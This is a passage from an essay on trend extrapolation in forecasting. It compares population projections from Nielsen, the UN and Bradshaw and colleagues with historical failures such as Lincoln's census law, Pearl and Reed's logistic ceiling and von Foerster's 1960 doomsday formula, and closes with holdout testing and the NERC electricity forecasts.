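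The obvious benchmark is the UN's own projection. *World Population Prospects 2024*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and be 10.2 billion in 2100. The UN normally issues a revision every two years, but its Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as current in October 2026.

| Projection | People in 2100 | Peak or ceiling |
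|---|---|---|
| 2% a year from 1968 | 48 billion | none |
| Nielsen, rate falling by a fixed proportion | 12.4 billion | ceiling of 15.6 billion |
| Nielsen, rate falling in a straight line | 11.8 billion | 11.8 billion in 2105 |
| UN, 2015 revision | 11.2 billion | none before 2100 |
| UN, 2024 revision | 10.2 billion | 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s |

Nielsen's lines are already above INED's figure for 2026. They give growth of 0.95% and 0.93%, while INED gives 0.83%, the difference between 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people. (INED's figure is itself a short projection, because the UN's estimates end in 2023.) The gap of 0.12 points equals ten years of decline on the straight line, which falls by 0.012 points a year and would not reach 0.83% until 2036. Restarting that line from 8.3 billion people and 0.83% growth, with the same slope, makes the population peak earlier, in 2095,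 and lower, at 11.1 billion.

The slope matters even more. The next table starts from Nielsen's 2017 values and changes only the yearly fall in the growth rate.

| Yearly fall in the growth rate | Peak year | Peak population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 points | 2123 | 12.9 billion |
| 0.012 points (Nielsen's line) | 2105 | 11.8 billion |
| 0.015 points | 2087 | 10.7 billion |
| 0.018 points | 2076 | 10.1 billion |

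The last row uses the average fall over the past 60 years. Nielsen's line has a gentler slope because the growth rate fell slowly after 2000, and in 2017 it was reasonable to expect that to continue. Seventeen years of data cannot determine a slope to within a few thousandths of a point, the precision this projection requires.

With the right slope, the method comes very close to the UN's result. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses UN data, gives a projected growth rate of 0.5% in 2046. A straight line from 0.83% in 2026 through that value reaches zero in 2076, when the population would be 10.2 billion. The UN's peak is slightly higher and about eight years later because its growth rate falls more slowly towards the end.

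### How the United Nations projects population

The UN projects population with the cohort-component method, which calculates the growth rate from births, deaths and migration instead of extrapolating it. UN demographers divide each country's population by age and sex, then move it forward a year at a time. They apply death rates to each age group, apply birth rates to women of each childbearing age, and add or subtract migrants. Survivors become a year older, newborns enter the youngest age group, and the calculation repeats.

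A toy population with three age groups of 25 years each shows what the method can detect. Everyone dies at 75, and each generation has as many children as it has members. The numbers are in billions.

| | Under 25 | 25 to 49 | 50 to 74 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After 25 years | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| After 50 years | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| After 75 years | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The population grows by half although no generation is larger than its parents' generation, because the large young groups replace smaller old ones. Demographers call this population momentum. Extrapolating from only the first two totals gives growth of 1.15% a year and a projection of 10.7 billion after 50 years. If each generation instead has 20% fewer children than it has members, the totals are 6, 7.4, 7.3 and 5.9 billion. The population then grows by about 0.8% a year for the first 25 years, even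 though it will later shrink unless people start having more children.

The world's population is in a similar position. INED's table lists global fertility at 2.23 births per woman, while a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. If fertility stayed at that level and the age structure stabilized, the population would grow by about 6% per generation, or roughly 0.2% a year. It is growing at 0.83% a year because so many people are of childbearing age and so few are old. UN DESA attributes 79% of the growth it expects up to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to this youthful age structure. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will keep rising until the late 2050s, from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion. Extending a line through past growth rates uses none of this information about fertility and age structure.

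It is harder to say how much of the gap between Nielsen and the UN comes from the method. In 2015, with nearly the same data, the UN projected 11.2 billion for 2100, which is 5% below Nielsen's straight line and 10% below the other. Nielsen called the agreement "remarkably close", and at the time it was. The UN's figure has since fallen by a billion, although its method stayed the same. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the UN's 2019 edition projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing. The 2022 edition was the first to project a peak this century, of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition moved it to just under 10.3 billion in 2084.

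Most of that change comes from new data on births. According to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), the UN moved its projected peak earlier partly because fertility had fallen further than expected in some of the largest countries, especially China. UN DESA now gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. An age-group projection can be badly wrong if its assumptions about births are wrong, and the UN's assumptions have been too high in several consecutive revisions.

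The UN's projections may still be too high. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. Using data since 1950 for more than 200 countries and territories, they found that fertility was still trending downwards in 219 of them, with no clear sign of a lasting floor in any. Their model has the world's population peaking at 9.0 billion in 2056. Their disagreement with the UN is mainly about whether fertility will stop falling, which is unresolved. That question is narrower and more useful to argue about than the slope of a line through total growth rates, because researchers can check it against births in each country every year.

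### China at half a percent a year

Nielsen's projection for China is a good test of the growth-rate method because it followed the method's rules and failed. In 2017 Nielsen noted that China's population growth rate had fallen from a peak of 1.6% in 1988 to about 0.5%, had stayed there for ten years, and had recently begun to edge up. Nielsen calculated that if the rate held, China would have 2.2 billion people in 2100 and 3.6 billion in 2200.

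The UN now projects that China will have 633 million people in 2100, less than a third of Nielsen's figure, and counts it among the countries whose populations have already peaked. That projection could easily be wrong by a wide margin, because it depends on births over the next 74 years, but the downward direction is no longer in doubt.

Nielsen said "if", so the calculation was a projection, not a forecast, but the condition was a poor choice. Ten years at 0.5% is growth of about 5%, or 0.07 of a doubling, far too little to tell a constant rate from a changing one. Births already suggested that the rate would fall, since Chinese fertility had been below replacement for a long time, as Our World in Data notes. The population was growing only because the large generations born earlier were having their children and living longer than their parents. This corresponds to the first 25 years of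 the toy population in the version with fewer children.

Used in 2017, the UN's method would not have projected 633 million either, because fertility fell much further afterwards. But an age-group projection that held fertility at its 2017 level would have shown the population peaking and then shrinking, which no line through the previous ten years of growth rates could have predicted.

### When to split a series into its causes

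Splitting a series works unusually well for population because most of the people who will have children in 2045 are already alive, and demographers know roughly how many there are. The method helps most when the forecaster can measure something today that will affect the total later. For example, a company's current orders help predict its later deliveries.

Splitting a total into parts also helps when the parts are growing at different rates. Suppose a total consists of two equal parts, one shrinking by 0.5% a year and the other growing by 2%, so that the total is growing at 0.75%. If neither part changes its rate, then after 50 years the total is 20% larger than a fixed 0.75% would make it, and it is growing at 1.4% a year because the growing part now makes up most of it. The UN's 2024 revision projects that the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked will lose 14%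 of their population over 30 years, while nine others, including Nigeria and Somalia according to AP, will double theirs. The global growth rate is an average across both groups, and their weights in that average change every year.

But every extra part needs its own assumption, and those assumptions can be wrong together. If the causes are no easier to predict than the total, splitting the series adds work without improving accuracy. For example, splitting sales of a new product into the number of customers and the spending of each replaces one uncertain trend with two. Without long records of the parts, a line through the growth rate of the total is often the best option. It also takes so little work that it is worth drawing as a check on a more detailed model. Nielsen's line and the UN's 2015 projection differed by only 5% in 2100, whereas a twofold difference would have needed an explanation.

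### The growth rate against population size

A more recent attempt uses the second of the three lines, in which the growth rate falls with size. *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) plots the world's population growth rate for each year from 1800 to 2023 against population. The growth rate rose with population until 1949 and had no clear relationship to it during the 1950s. Since 1962 the rate has fallen by about 0.24 percentage points for each additional billion people, and a straight line accounts for 95% of its variation.

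Extending the line to zero growth gives a maximum population of 11.7 to 12.4 billion. This range covers only uncertainty in the fitted line, and adding random errors of 1% to the population figures widens it to 11.6 to 13.4 billion. Fitting seven regions separately and adding up their maximums gives 10.9 to 14.9 billion. Much of that spread comes from Sub-Saharan Africa, where the growth rate began to fall with population size only in 2010.

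Bradshaw and colleagues also tried making the growth rate fall with the logarithm of population. This gives the Gompertz curve again, the same form as Nielsen's exponentially falling rate. The evidence favored the straight line over this curve by nearly 2,000 to 1. Such ratios overstate the evidence when neighboring years resemble each other, as they do here, but the result counts against Nielsen's ceiling of 15.6 billion.

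The paper's dates for the maximum population are less convincing than its estimates of the size. It puts the maximum between 2067 and 2076, but a logistic curve approaches its ceiling without ever reaching it. Integrating the fitted line from 8.1 billion people in 2023 gives about 10.7 billion in 2070 and 11.4 billion in 2100. To reach 11.7 billion by 2067, the world would have to add about 81 million people every year. It now adds about 69 million a year, and according to the fitted line that number should shrink.

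The projection also depends on whether the growth rate is plotted against population or against time. The world's population has risen in nearly a straight line since 1962, by about 80 million a year, so a growth rate that falls steadily with population also falls steadily with time. We can't tell from the data which one drives the decline, but the two trends give different projections. If the growth rate keeps falling in line with population, the population levels off at around 12 billion. If the rate starts at 0.83% in 2026 and keeps falling by 0.018 percentage points a year, the population peaks at about 10 billion in 2072 and then declines.

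P. J. Haubrock makes a related objection, one of seven, in a published comment on the paper. Haubrock argues that the fall in growth since the 1960s reflects the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates that most societies have gone through, and is not evidence about the planet's limits. The comment also argues that a logistic model does not suit a population whose circumstances keep changing, that global population is a poor measure of crowding, and that two series with trends will correlate whether or not one affects the other.

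In *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’* (2026), Bradshaw and colleagues answer that their line only summarizes the net relationship between growth and population size and assumes no particular mechanism. They add that the relationship has held for more than 60 years and appears in every region. They also argue that the demographic transition describes what happened but does not explain it. They accept that their correlations with climate and emissions do not prove causes. On shared trends, they argue that a growth rate is closer to a trendless series than a population is. That is generally true, but this growth rate has a clear trend, having fallen from over 2% to under 1% in six decades.

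The reply is fair for a summary of past growth, which needs no mechanism, but a projection needs a reason to expect the trend to continue. If crowding slows growth, the growth rate should stop falling as the population levels off. If education, contraception and changing ideas about family size slow it, the rate could keep falling below zero, whatever the population size. The regional evidence and the fertility data favor the second explanation, so 12 billion looks more like an upper bound than a best guess. Bradshaw and colleagues also find that their maximum matches the UN's high scenario better than its medium one.

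The "sustainable" capacity in the paper's title is a separate number, about 2.5 billion, the population at which growth was fastest before 1950. Choosing it as a benchmark is a value judgment, and the team concedes in its reply that any sustainable capacity involves such judgments.

### A projected peak that has come due

Most projections of this kind take too long to test. In *Towards a better understanding of the Anthropocene*, Nielsen fitted straight lines to the growth rates of several measures of human activity and read off the dates when the lines reach zero. Air transport would peak in 2036, electricity from fossil fuels around 2045 and meat production around 2070. Global carbon dioxide emissions would peak much sooner, at 37.53 billion tonnes in 2025.

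The Global Carbon Project, which compiles the standard yearly estimates, put emissions from fossil fuels and cement at 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, about 1.1% more than in 2024. Nielsen's figure was within 2% of that. But emissions were already around 37 billion tonnes when Nielsen made the projection, so a guess of no change would have been nearly as accurate. The growth rate is a harder test of the projection, and it was still above zero in 2025. Because it varies by a percentage point or two from year to year, a peak within a few years of Nielsen's date is still possible, and it will take several more years of data to tell.

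## Long, well-fitted trends that broke

Most of the projections described so far are for dates decades away, but three older population projections can already be checked. Each was based on at least seventy years of data and a curve that fitted those data closely, and each turned out badly wrong.

### Lincoln's census law

In his annual message to Congress in December 1862, President Abraham Lincoln projected the population of the United States to 1930. He wanted the federal government to borrow money to compensate states that abolished slavery, and he argued that a much larger population would find the debt easier to repay. His table, printed in *Union Letters, Orders, Reports*, a volume of official Civil War records, lists the growth between successive censuses from 1790 to 1860 as 35.0, 36.5, 33.1, 33.5, 32.7, 35.9 and 35.6% per decade. All seven rates are within two percentage points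 of their 34.6% average. Lincoln called this law of increase "inflexible" and therefore reliable, applied the average rate to the next seven decades, and projected 251.7 million people in 1930.

The series passes the usual tests for exponential growth. The population had grown eightfold, or three doublings, and every count lies within 2% of an exponential curve drawn through the first and last. Lincoln also looked for a limit to growth, and calculated that at Europe's average density of 73⅓ people per square mile the country would hold about 217 million, which he expected around 1925. He saw no reason for growth to slow before then, because the states already denser than Europe, apart from New York, were growing as fast as ever.

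| Census | Lincoln's projection (millions) | Count (millions) | Overshoot | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 6% | 26.6% |
| 1880 | 57.0 | 50.2 | 14% | 26.0% |
| 1890 | 76.7 | 62.9 | 22% | 25.5% |
| 1900 | 103.2 | 76.0 | 36% | 20.7% |
| 1910 | 138.9 | 92.0 | 51% | 21.0% |
| 1920 | 187.0 | 105.7 | 77% | 14.9% |
| 1930 | 251.7 | 122.8 | 105% | 16.1% |

The counts come from Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*, which uses a corrected figure for 1870. The original count that year was 38.6 million.

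Lincoln had made his projection conditional on Americans not throwing the chance away through disunion or a long war. The Civil War can explain slow growth in the 1860s, but growth did not recover afterwards. Even a projection made in 1880, applying the new rate of 26% per decade to the 1870 count, would have given 159 million people in 1930, about 30% too many. According to House Divided, a Civil War archive at Dickinson College, Lincoln had told Congress a year before the message that some people then alive would see a Union of 250 million. The population was still just short of that in 1990, at 249.6 million, when even a baby born in 1861 would have been 129.

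The seven decade rates showed no sign of a slowdown, and the last two were above average, but one component of growth was already falling. American women had been having fewer children since at least 1800, according to *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920*. The total growth rate stayed level because immigration made up the difference. In the 1850s, 2.7 million immigrants arrived, accounting for a third of that decade's population increase. Without them, the population would have grown by only about 24%.

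With other sources adding 24% to the population each decade, immigrants would have had to add nearly 11% to keep total growth at 34.6%. Starting from the 187 million people Lincoln projected for 1920, that would have taken about 20 million arrivals in the 1920s. The country recorded 33 million arrivals in the whole period from 1790 to 1920.

Lincoln's contemporaries had the immigration figures. *Resources of the United States*, a pamphlet of the 1860s, first assumed growth of one third per decade, which gives a population of 41.9 million in 1870. It also calculated a figure of 40.7 million if the wartime fall in immigration continued, which its writer thought unlikely. The lower figure was only 2% above the corrected count, while Lincoln's was 6% above it. One decade is weak evidence, but lower immigration was a sound reason to reduce the projection.

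### Pearl and Reed's ceiling

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed published a curve for the same population in which growth did slow down. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints their reasoning. They supposed that the yearly increase in a limited area is proportional to both the present population and the unused capacity for supporting people, which gives a logistic curve. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had published the same curve some eighty years earlier, using the American census figures up to 1840 as his example of a population that was still growing exponentially.

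Pearl and Reed's curve was

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32e^(−0.0313x)),

where y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. It passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910 and misses the other ten by about 3% at most. The ceiling is 197 million. The curve reaches half of that in 1914, so all thirteen counts came from its lower half.

| Census | 1920 curve (millions) | Count (millions) | Error | Decade growth on the curve | Decade growth counted |
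|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% | 14.0% | 16.1% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 | +3.5% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −1.8% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11% | 7.1% | 18.5% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17% | 5.5% | 13.3% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34% | 2.4% | 12.7% |

The curve forecast the population very well for forty years. In 1950 it was only 1.8% too low, whereas extending the growth rate of the 1900s, 21% a decade, would have given 197 million people, 30% too many.

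The curve matched the population's size better in 1950 than in 1940 because a slow decade and a fast one had nearly cancelled out. But its growth rate was already wrong. The population had grown 14.9% in the 1940s, twice as fast as in the 1930s, and a logistic growth rate can only fall. The statistician Udny Yule had given this test in a 1925 address, which Shulman also reprints. He said that a population whose percentage growth is steadily rising, apart from passing disturbances, is not on a simple logistic curve.

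*The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) checked the curve against the new census. Pearl, Reed and Kish said they did not know whether the low count was a fluctuation or a new trend. They refitted the curve to all the data, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The refit missed the 1960 count by 15%, more than the original did, because the low births of the Depression had pulled its ceiling down. Population growth sped up during the postwar baby boom, and by 1970 the population had passed both ceilings. Texas A&M's logistic fit to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442 million, and it puts the 1790 population at 7.8 million, twice the census count.

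Pearl and colleagues had always said that a population would stay on its curve only if no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" changed its circumstances. Wars and plagues would count, but larger families in a prosperous country hardly seem cataclysmic. If any change in how people live can excuse a wrong forecast, the forecast rules out very little.

The more serious fault was in the ceiling, which Pearl and Reed described as the population that the area could support but inferred only from the bend in the curve. Their ceiling of 197 million works out to 67 people per square mile, less than the European average that Lincoln used in 1862. Massachusetts already had 157 per square mile then and was still growing quickly. Cities draw in people from elsewhere, so one state is a weak guide to a whole country, but the comparison should have raised doubts about 197 million as a physical limit.

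Pearl made the same kind of projection for the world. When there were about 2.1 billion people, he projected that the population would follow a logistic curve and level off at 2.6 billion some 160 years later, according to Time's *Flattened Population*. The population passed 2.6 billion in the early 1950s.

### Infinity in November 2026

The third projection erred in the opposite direction. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science* that November, projected that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The paper was something of a sensation in newspapers around the world, according to *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026).

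The model begins with dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a is its growth rate. Biologists often let a fall as a population becomes crowded, which leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that this suits fruit flies in a bottle but not people, who can communicate and so cooperate against nature. A larger population should cooperate more effectively and grow faster. They therefore set a = a₀N^(1/k), and the solution is

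N = K/τ^k,

where τ is the time left until "doomsday".

They fitted the three constants by least squares to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The fit gave an exponent k of 0.990 ± 0.009, a K of 1.79 × 10¹¹, and a date of 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. Because k is so close to 1, the growth order is almost exactly 2, and each doubling takes half of the time remaining before that date. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%.

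"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" presented its extrapolation with confidence. By its calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of infinite population to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own extrapolation went only 4% beyond the last observation. That figure is right in calendar years, but the extrapolation is hopeless when measured in doublings, because the data cover about five and the fitted curve has infinitely many in the remaining 66 years.

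| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.7% | about 2% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2017 | 18.6 | 7.6 | 10% | 1.1% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% | 0.8% |

Willms (2010) points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. By then the growth rate had been falling for three decades. In the early 1960s the population was growing at 2.2% a year, well above the formula's 1.55%, which put it ahead. The formula's rising growth rate overtook the actual rate in the mid-1970s, but its population took about twenty more years to catch up. Anyone who compared only population sizes in 1990 would have called the model a success, some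 fifteen years after the actual growth rate had fallen below the formula's.

The 5.5-year error was no help either, because it covers only the uncertainty in the date from fitting the formula to the 24 estimates, not the chance that the formula stops holding.

### What the authors meant

As the date approached, several people revisited the paper. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), Joel Cohen, who studies populations at Rockefeller University, explained that 13 November was chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date does fall on that day, but its margin of error is 5.5 years either way, so naming an exact day was a joke. Cohen also criticized von Foerster for not accounting for people choosing to have fewer children.

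Javier Birchenall's reassessment in *Science* credited the model for its novelty and early successes and described its eventual failure. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who had known von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, thought this too literal. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek, and that its larger point was that extrapolation from past data fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

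The 1960 paper supports part of this. Its last page proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, so von Foerster and his two coauthors clearly thought the trend could change. They also calculated that their formula put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, and treated the result as a joke. But the paper doesn't argue that induction fails, and it expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will go on feeding a growing population for at least three more generations. Rocha's account of the conversation is good evidence of what von Foerster later took the paper to mean, but weaker evidence of what he and his coauthors set out to show in 1960.

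The cut in births that the paper called extraordinarily difficult has since happened. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Some governments pushed hard for fewer births, but much of the fall came from couples deciding for themselves to have fewer children.

### Rounding off the infinity

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko finds, using newer data, that the reciprocal of world population fell in nearly a straight line from about 1800 to 2000, on course to reach zero in 2030. After 2000 the points rise above the line. To keep the reciprocal from reaching zero, Yakovenko modifies the hyperbola, replacing the time left, 2030 − t, with √((2030 − t)² + 32²), where t is the year. In the modified formula, population peaks in 2030 at 8.23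 billion and falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

Yakovenko justifies the cutoff by arguing that the growth time (1 divided by the growth rate) cannot shrink much below a human life span. On the rounded curve, the growth time never falls below 64 years.

Yakovenko's projection improves on the 1960 one because it uses a limit from outside the series, but its curve no longer matches the data. The world already has 8.3 billion people, more than the projected maximum, and its population is growing at 0.83% a year, while the curve gives 0.38% for 2026. To reach zero by 2030, the growth rate would have to fall by about 0.2 percentage points a year, more than ten times its average pace over the past sixty years. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly below the United Nations' figures, but that difference does not explain a growth rate twice as high as the curve's.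 Yakovenko remarks that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history, which is true, but it would still matter for planning schools and pensions.

Adding a limit to a growth curve also does not determine the curve's shape. In 1996 the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza rounded off the same kind of hyperbola by capping the yearly increase instead of the population, so his projected population levels off and never declines. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's version because it puts the peak yearly increase around 2030, decades after the actual peak. Demographers do not have to choose between such curves because they project births and deaths separately.

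### Hyperbolic growth in world output

World economic output also grew faster than exponentially for most of recorded history. In estimates by the economist Brad DeLong that leave out the value of new kinds of goods, successive doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. On average, each doubling took 55% as long as the one before, which corresponds to a growth order of about 1.9. If that ratio had continued, all the remaining doublings would have fitted into 18 years and output would have become infinite in 1993. Instead, the next doubling took about 20 years, and growth has been slower since 1975 than in the years just before.

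This may have been the end of hyperbolic growth. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. From the 1960s, richer societies turned their gains into higher incomes and smaller families, so more output no longer led to more people. World output has doubled about three times since the mid-1960s, while its growth rate has fallen from 5–6% a year to around 3.5%. In earlier centuries, three doublings had almost always brought faster growth.

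The other reading is that the slowdown only interrupted the trend. Growth had stopped accelerating before. The two doublings between 1860 and 1940 took 40 years each, and then growth sped up again. On this view, sixty years is short next to two thousand, and extending the recent slow trend is no safer than extending the long one. The loop could also close again without more births if machines could do research, because an economy could then turn its output directly into more researchers. People who hold this view do not claim to know when the trend would restart, and any date between 2025 and 2075 would be consistent with it.

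Both readings assume that there was one smooth trend to end or interrupt, and the evidence for that is poor. Estimates of output before about 1800 are largely estimates of population multiplied by a guess at income per person, so they add little to the population figures. Yakovenko finds that population followed different curves at different times. It grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BC, then faster than exponentially until 1700, on a curve that would reach infinity only in 3130. Around 1700, population growth became four times as fast. An observer in 1700 with perfect data would therefore have projected infinite population about 1,100 years after Yakovenko's date of 2030, which casts doubt on the claim that Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years.

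The first reading fits the evidence since 1960 better, because it names a cause that demographers can see in the birth figures. The second requires a new cause to replace the old one. Its supporters should therefore argue about whether machines can take over research, and how fast, since the length of the old trend is weak evidence on that question. If world output grew faster than it did in the 1960s for several years in a row, that would be strong evidence for the second reading.

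### Checking causes and bounds

A forecaster with a long, well-fitted trend should ask what produces the growth, what would stop it, and whether the projection passes a physical or logical bound within the horizon. Lincoln pointed to empty land, Pearl and Reed to a limited area, and von Foerster and colleagues to human cooperation, but an explanation is useful only when it implies something the forecaster can check apart from the total. Lincoln's law required 20 million immigrants in the 1920s. Pearl and Reed's ceiling implied that growth would stop at densities where some states were growing fast. Von Foerster and colleagues' 1960 formula implied ever-higher growth rates, which would require birth rates to rise or death rates to fall.

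In 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. Unless birth rates rose, the population could have grown by at most 3.5% a year, even if nobody died. The growth rate in von Foerster and colleagues' formula passes 3.5% in 1998. With 50 births per 1,000, about as many as any large country has had, the limit would be 5%, which the formula passes in 2007. So they could have worked out in 1960 that their formula would fail at least 19 years before its predicted doomsday.

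The most useful bound for checking a projection is the one it reaches first. The paper famously says that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", but by its own formula, the world has one person per square yard of land only about nine hours before the end. A forecaster who considered only space would have found no problem until the final day.

Even the earliest bound gives only the latest date by which growth must change. World population growth peaked around 1963, some 35 years before the formula's growth rate reached 3.5%. Lincoln's projection passed no firm bound by 1930. Even extended to 2000, it would have given 2 billion Americans, or about 680 per square mile, which is crowded but not impossible, so only the question about causes would have helped him.

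A bound also has to come from outside the series, from a measurement that someone can dispute, such as a birth rate, the number of households or the size of a market. A ceiling taken from a fitted curve only restates the fit. Pearl and Reed's ceiling of 197 million moved to 184 million and then 442 million as more counts came in.

Fast growth reaches its limits quickly. If Anthropic's revenue grew 144% a quarter for a year, it would reach $600 billion a quarter. After a second year it would reach about $21 trillion a quarter, or some $85 trillion a year, which is most of what the world now produces. We can therefore tell without fitting a curve that such a rate could not have lasted two years.

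## Testing a projection and giving it a range

A forecaster can test a trend before relying on it by leaving out the most recent data, repeating the whole procedure on the rest, projecting over the omitted period and comparing the projection with what happened. Philippon used this kind of test to compare a line and an exponential for American productivity. A close fit to past data is no substitute for this test, as Lincoln's growth law showed.

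### Holding back data

A method tested from a single date can do well or badly by luck. *The Optimised Theta Method* (2015), a paper on automatic forecasting, describes the usual remedy, which is to move the starting date forward through the series, refit the method at each date and add up the errors. The choice of date can change which method looks more accurate. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, compared two simple methods on 645 yearly series. The first had the smaller average error, 16.0% against 16.1%, but when they dropped the last year from every series, the second did better, with 15.6% against 15.9%.

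The American census counts are enough for a small test of this kind. Using only the counts up to 1880, the forecaster projects the population of 1900, then repeats the 20-year projection from 1890 and each later census. The table compares two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that assumes the growth rate of the past decade will continue.

| Starting census | Count 20 years later (millions) | Error, no change | Error, constant growth rate |
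|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 76.0 | −34% | +5% |
| 1890 | 92.0 | −32% | +8% |
| 1900 | 105.7 | −28% | +5% |
| 1910 | 122.8 | −25% | +10% |
| 1920 | 131.7 | −20% | +6% |
| 1930 | 151.3 | −19% | +9% |
| 1940 | 179.3 | −27% | −16% |
| 1950 | 203.2 | −26% | −2% |

Projections that assume a constant growth rate missed by 7.5% on average, compared with 26% for projections that assume no change. A more complicated method is therefore worth using only if its average error is below 7.5%. But the constant-rate projections were too high six times in a row. Random errors should fall on both sides, so a run on one side suggests that the assumed form of growth is wrong. Here, the projections were too high because the growth rate was falling.

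The run of same-sign errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because projections from neighboring censuses overlap by a decade. Only three of the six, from 1880, 1900 and 1920, cover separate periods, and three random errors would all have the same sign one time in four.

The test is fair only if the forecaster uses only data available at the time. The table uses the corrected census figure for 1870, but a forecaster in 1880 had only the original count, which was lower. That count made growth in the 1870s look like 30% instead of 26%, so the projection for 1900 would have been 12% too high instead of 5%. Trying twenty rules on the held-back data and reporting the best one is also unfair, because the held-back data then helped choose the rule. A forecaster who wants to compare many rules needs a second stretch of held-back data for the final test.

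### The NERC fan

From the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year. By the rule of 70, this is a doubling every ten years, and utilities planned their power stations accordingly. Growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, but utilities lowered their forecasts much more gradually. From 1974, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, published the total of the utilities' ten-year projections every year.

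*The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) reports that these projections were too high and that NERC lowered the projected growth rate every year. On one graph, the projections spread out like the ribs of a fan, each below the last. According to NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, the ten-year growth forecast fell from 5.7% a year in 1977 to 4.7% in 1979, 3.4% in 1981, 2.8% in 1983 and 2.2% in 1985.

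Government statistics put electricity sales at 1.71 trillion kilowatt-hours in 1973, 1.95 trillion in 1977 and 2.46 trillion in 1987. This allows a rough comparison of the 1977 forecast with some simple rivals. (NERC counted electricity generated, which is slightly more than sales, but the two grow at nearly the same rate.)

| Projection made in 1977 | Sales in 1987 (trillion kWh) | Error |
|---|---|---|
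| No change | 1.95 | −21% |
| Growth rate since 1973, 3.3% a year | 2.69 | +9% |
| NERC forecast, 5.7% a year | 3.39 | +38% |
| Doubling in ten years | 3.90 | +59% |

A forecast of no growth would have been closer than the industry's. The 3.3% rule looks best, though it benefits from hindsight. In 1977 a forecaster could reasonably have blamed four slow years on an oil shock and a recession and expected the old rate to return, though that explanation became weaker each year.

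Revisions to the forecast were a better warning than its errors, because the error in a ten-year forecast isn't known for ten years. If forecasters are using everything they know, the next revision should be as likely to go up as down. NREL's figures show eight cuts in a row from 1977 to 1985, which at even odds would happen by chance once in 256 times. A utility manager who compared the forecasts in 1981 could have seen that each was lower than the last and discounted the new one, without knowing anything about electricity.

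National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a report on the projections from 1974 to 1983, suggests that forecasters did not foresee the economic slowdown, and that they either expected higher electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to them. Forecasters could have measured both causes while the errors were still growing.

The errors later changed sign. *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) reports that demand ran slightly above the forecasts for several years after 1987, and that the utilities raised their projections by little more than each year's miss. By then many utilities had a reason to forecast low, because a high forecast brought pressure from regulators to commit to large new plants. A forecaster's incentives can keep errors on one side even when the forecast assumes the right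 form of growth. Expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power also erred on one side, and were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

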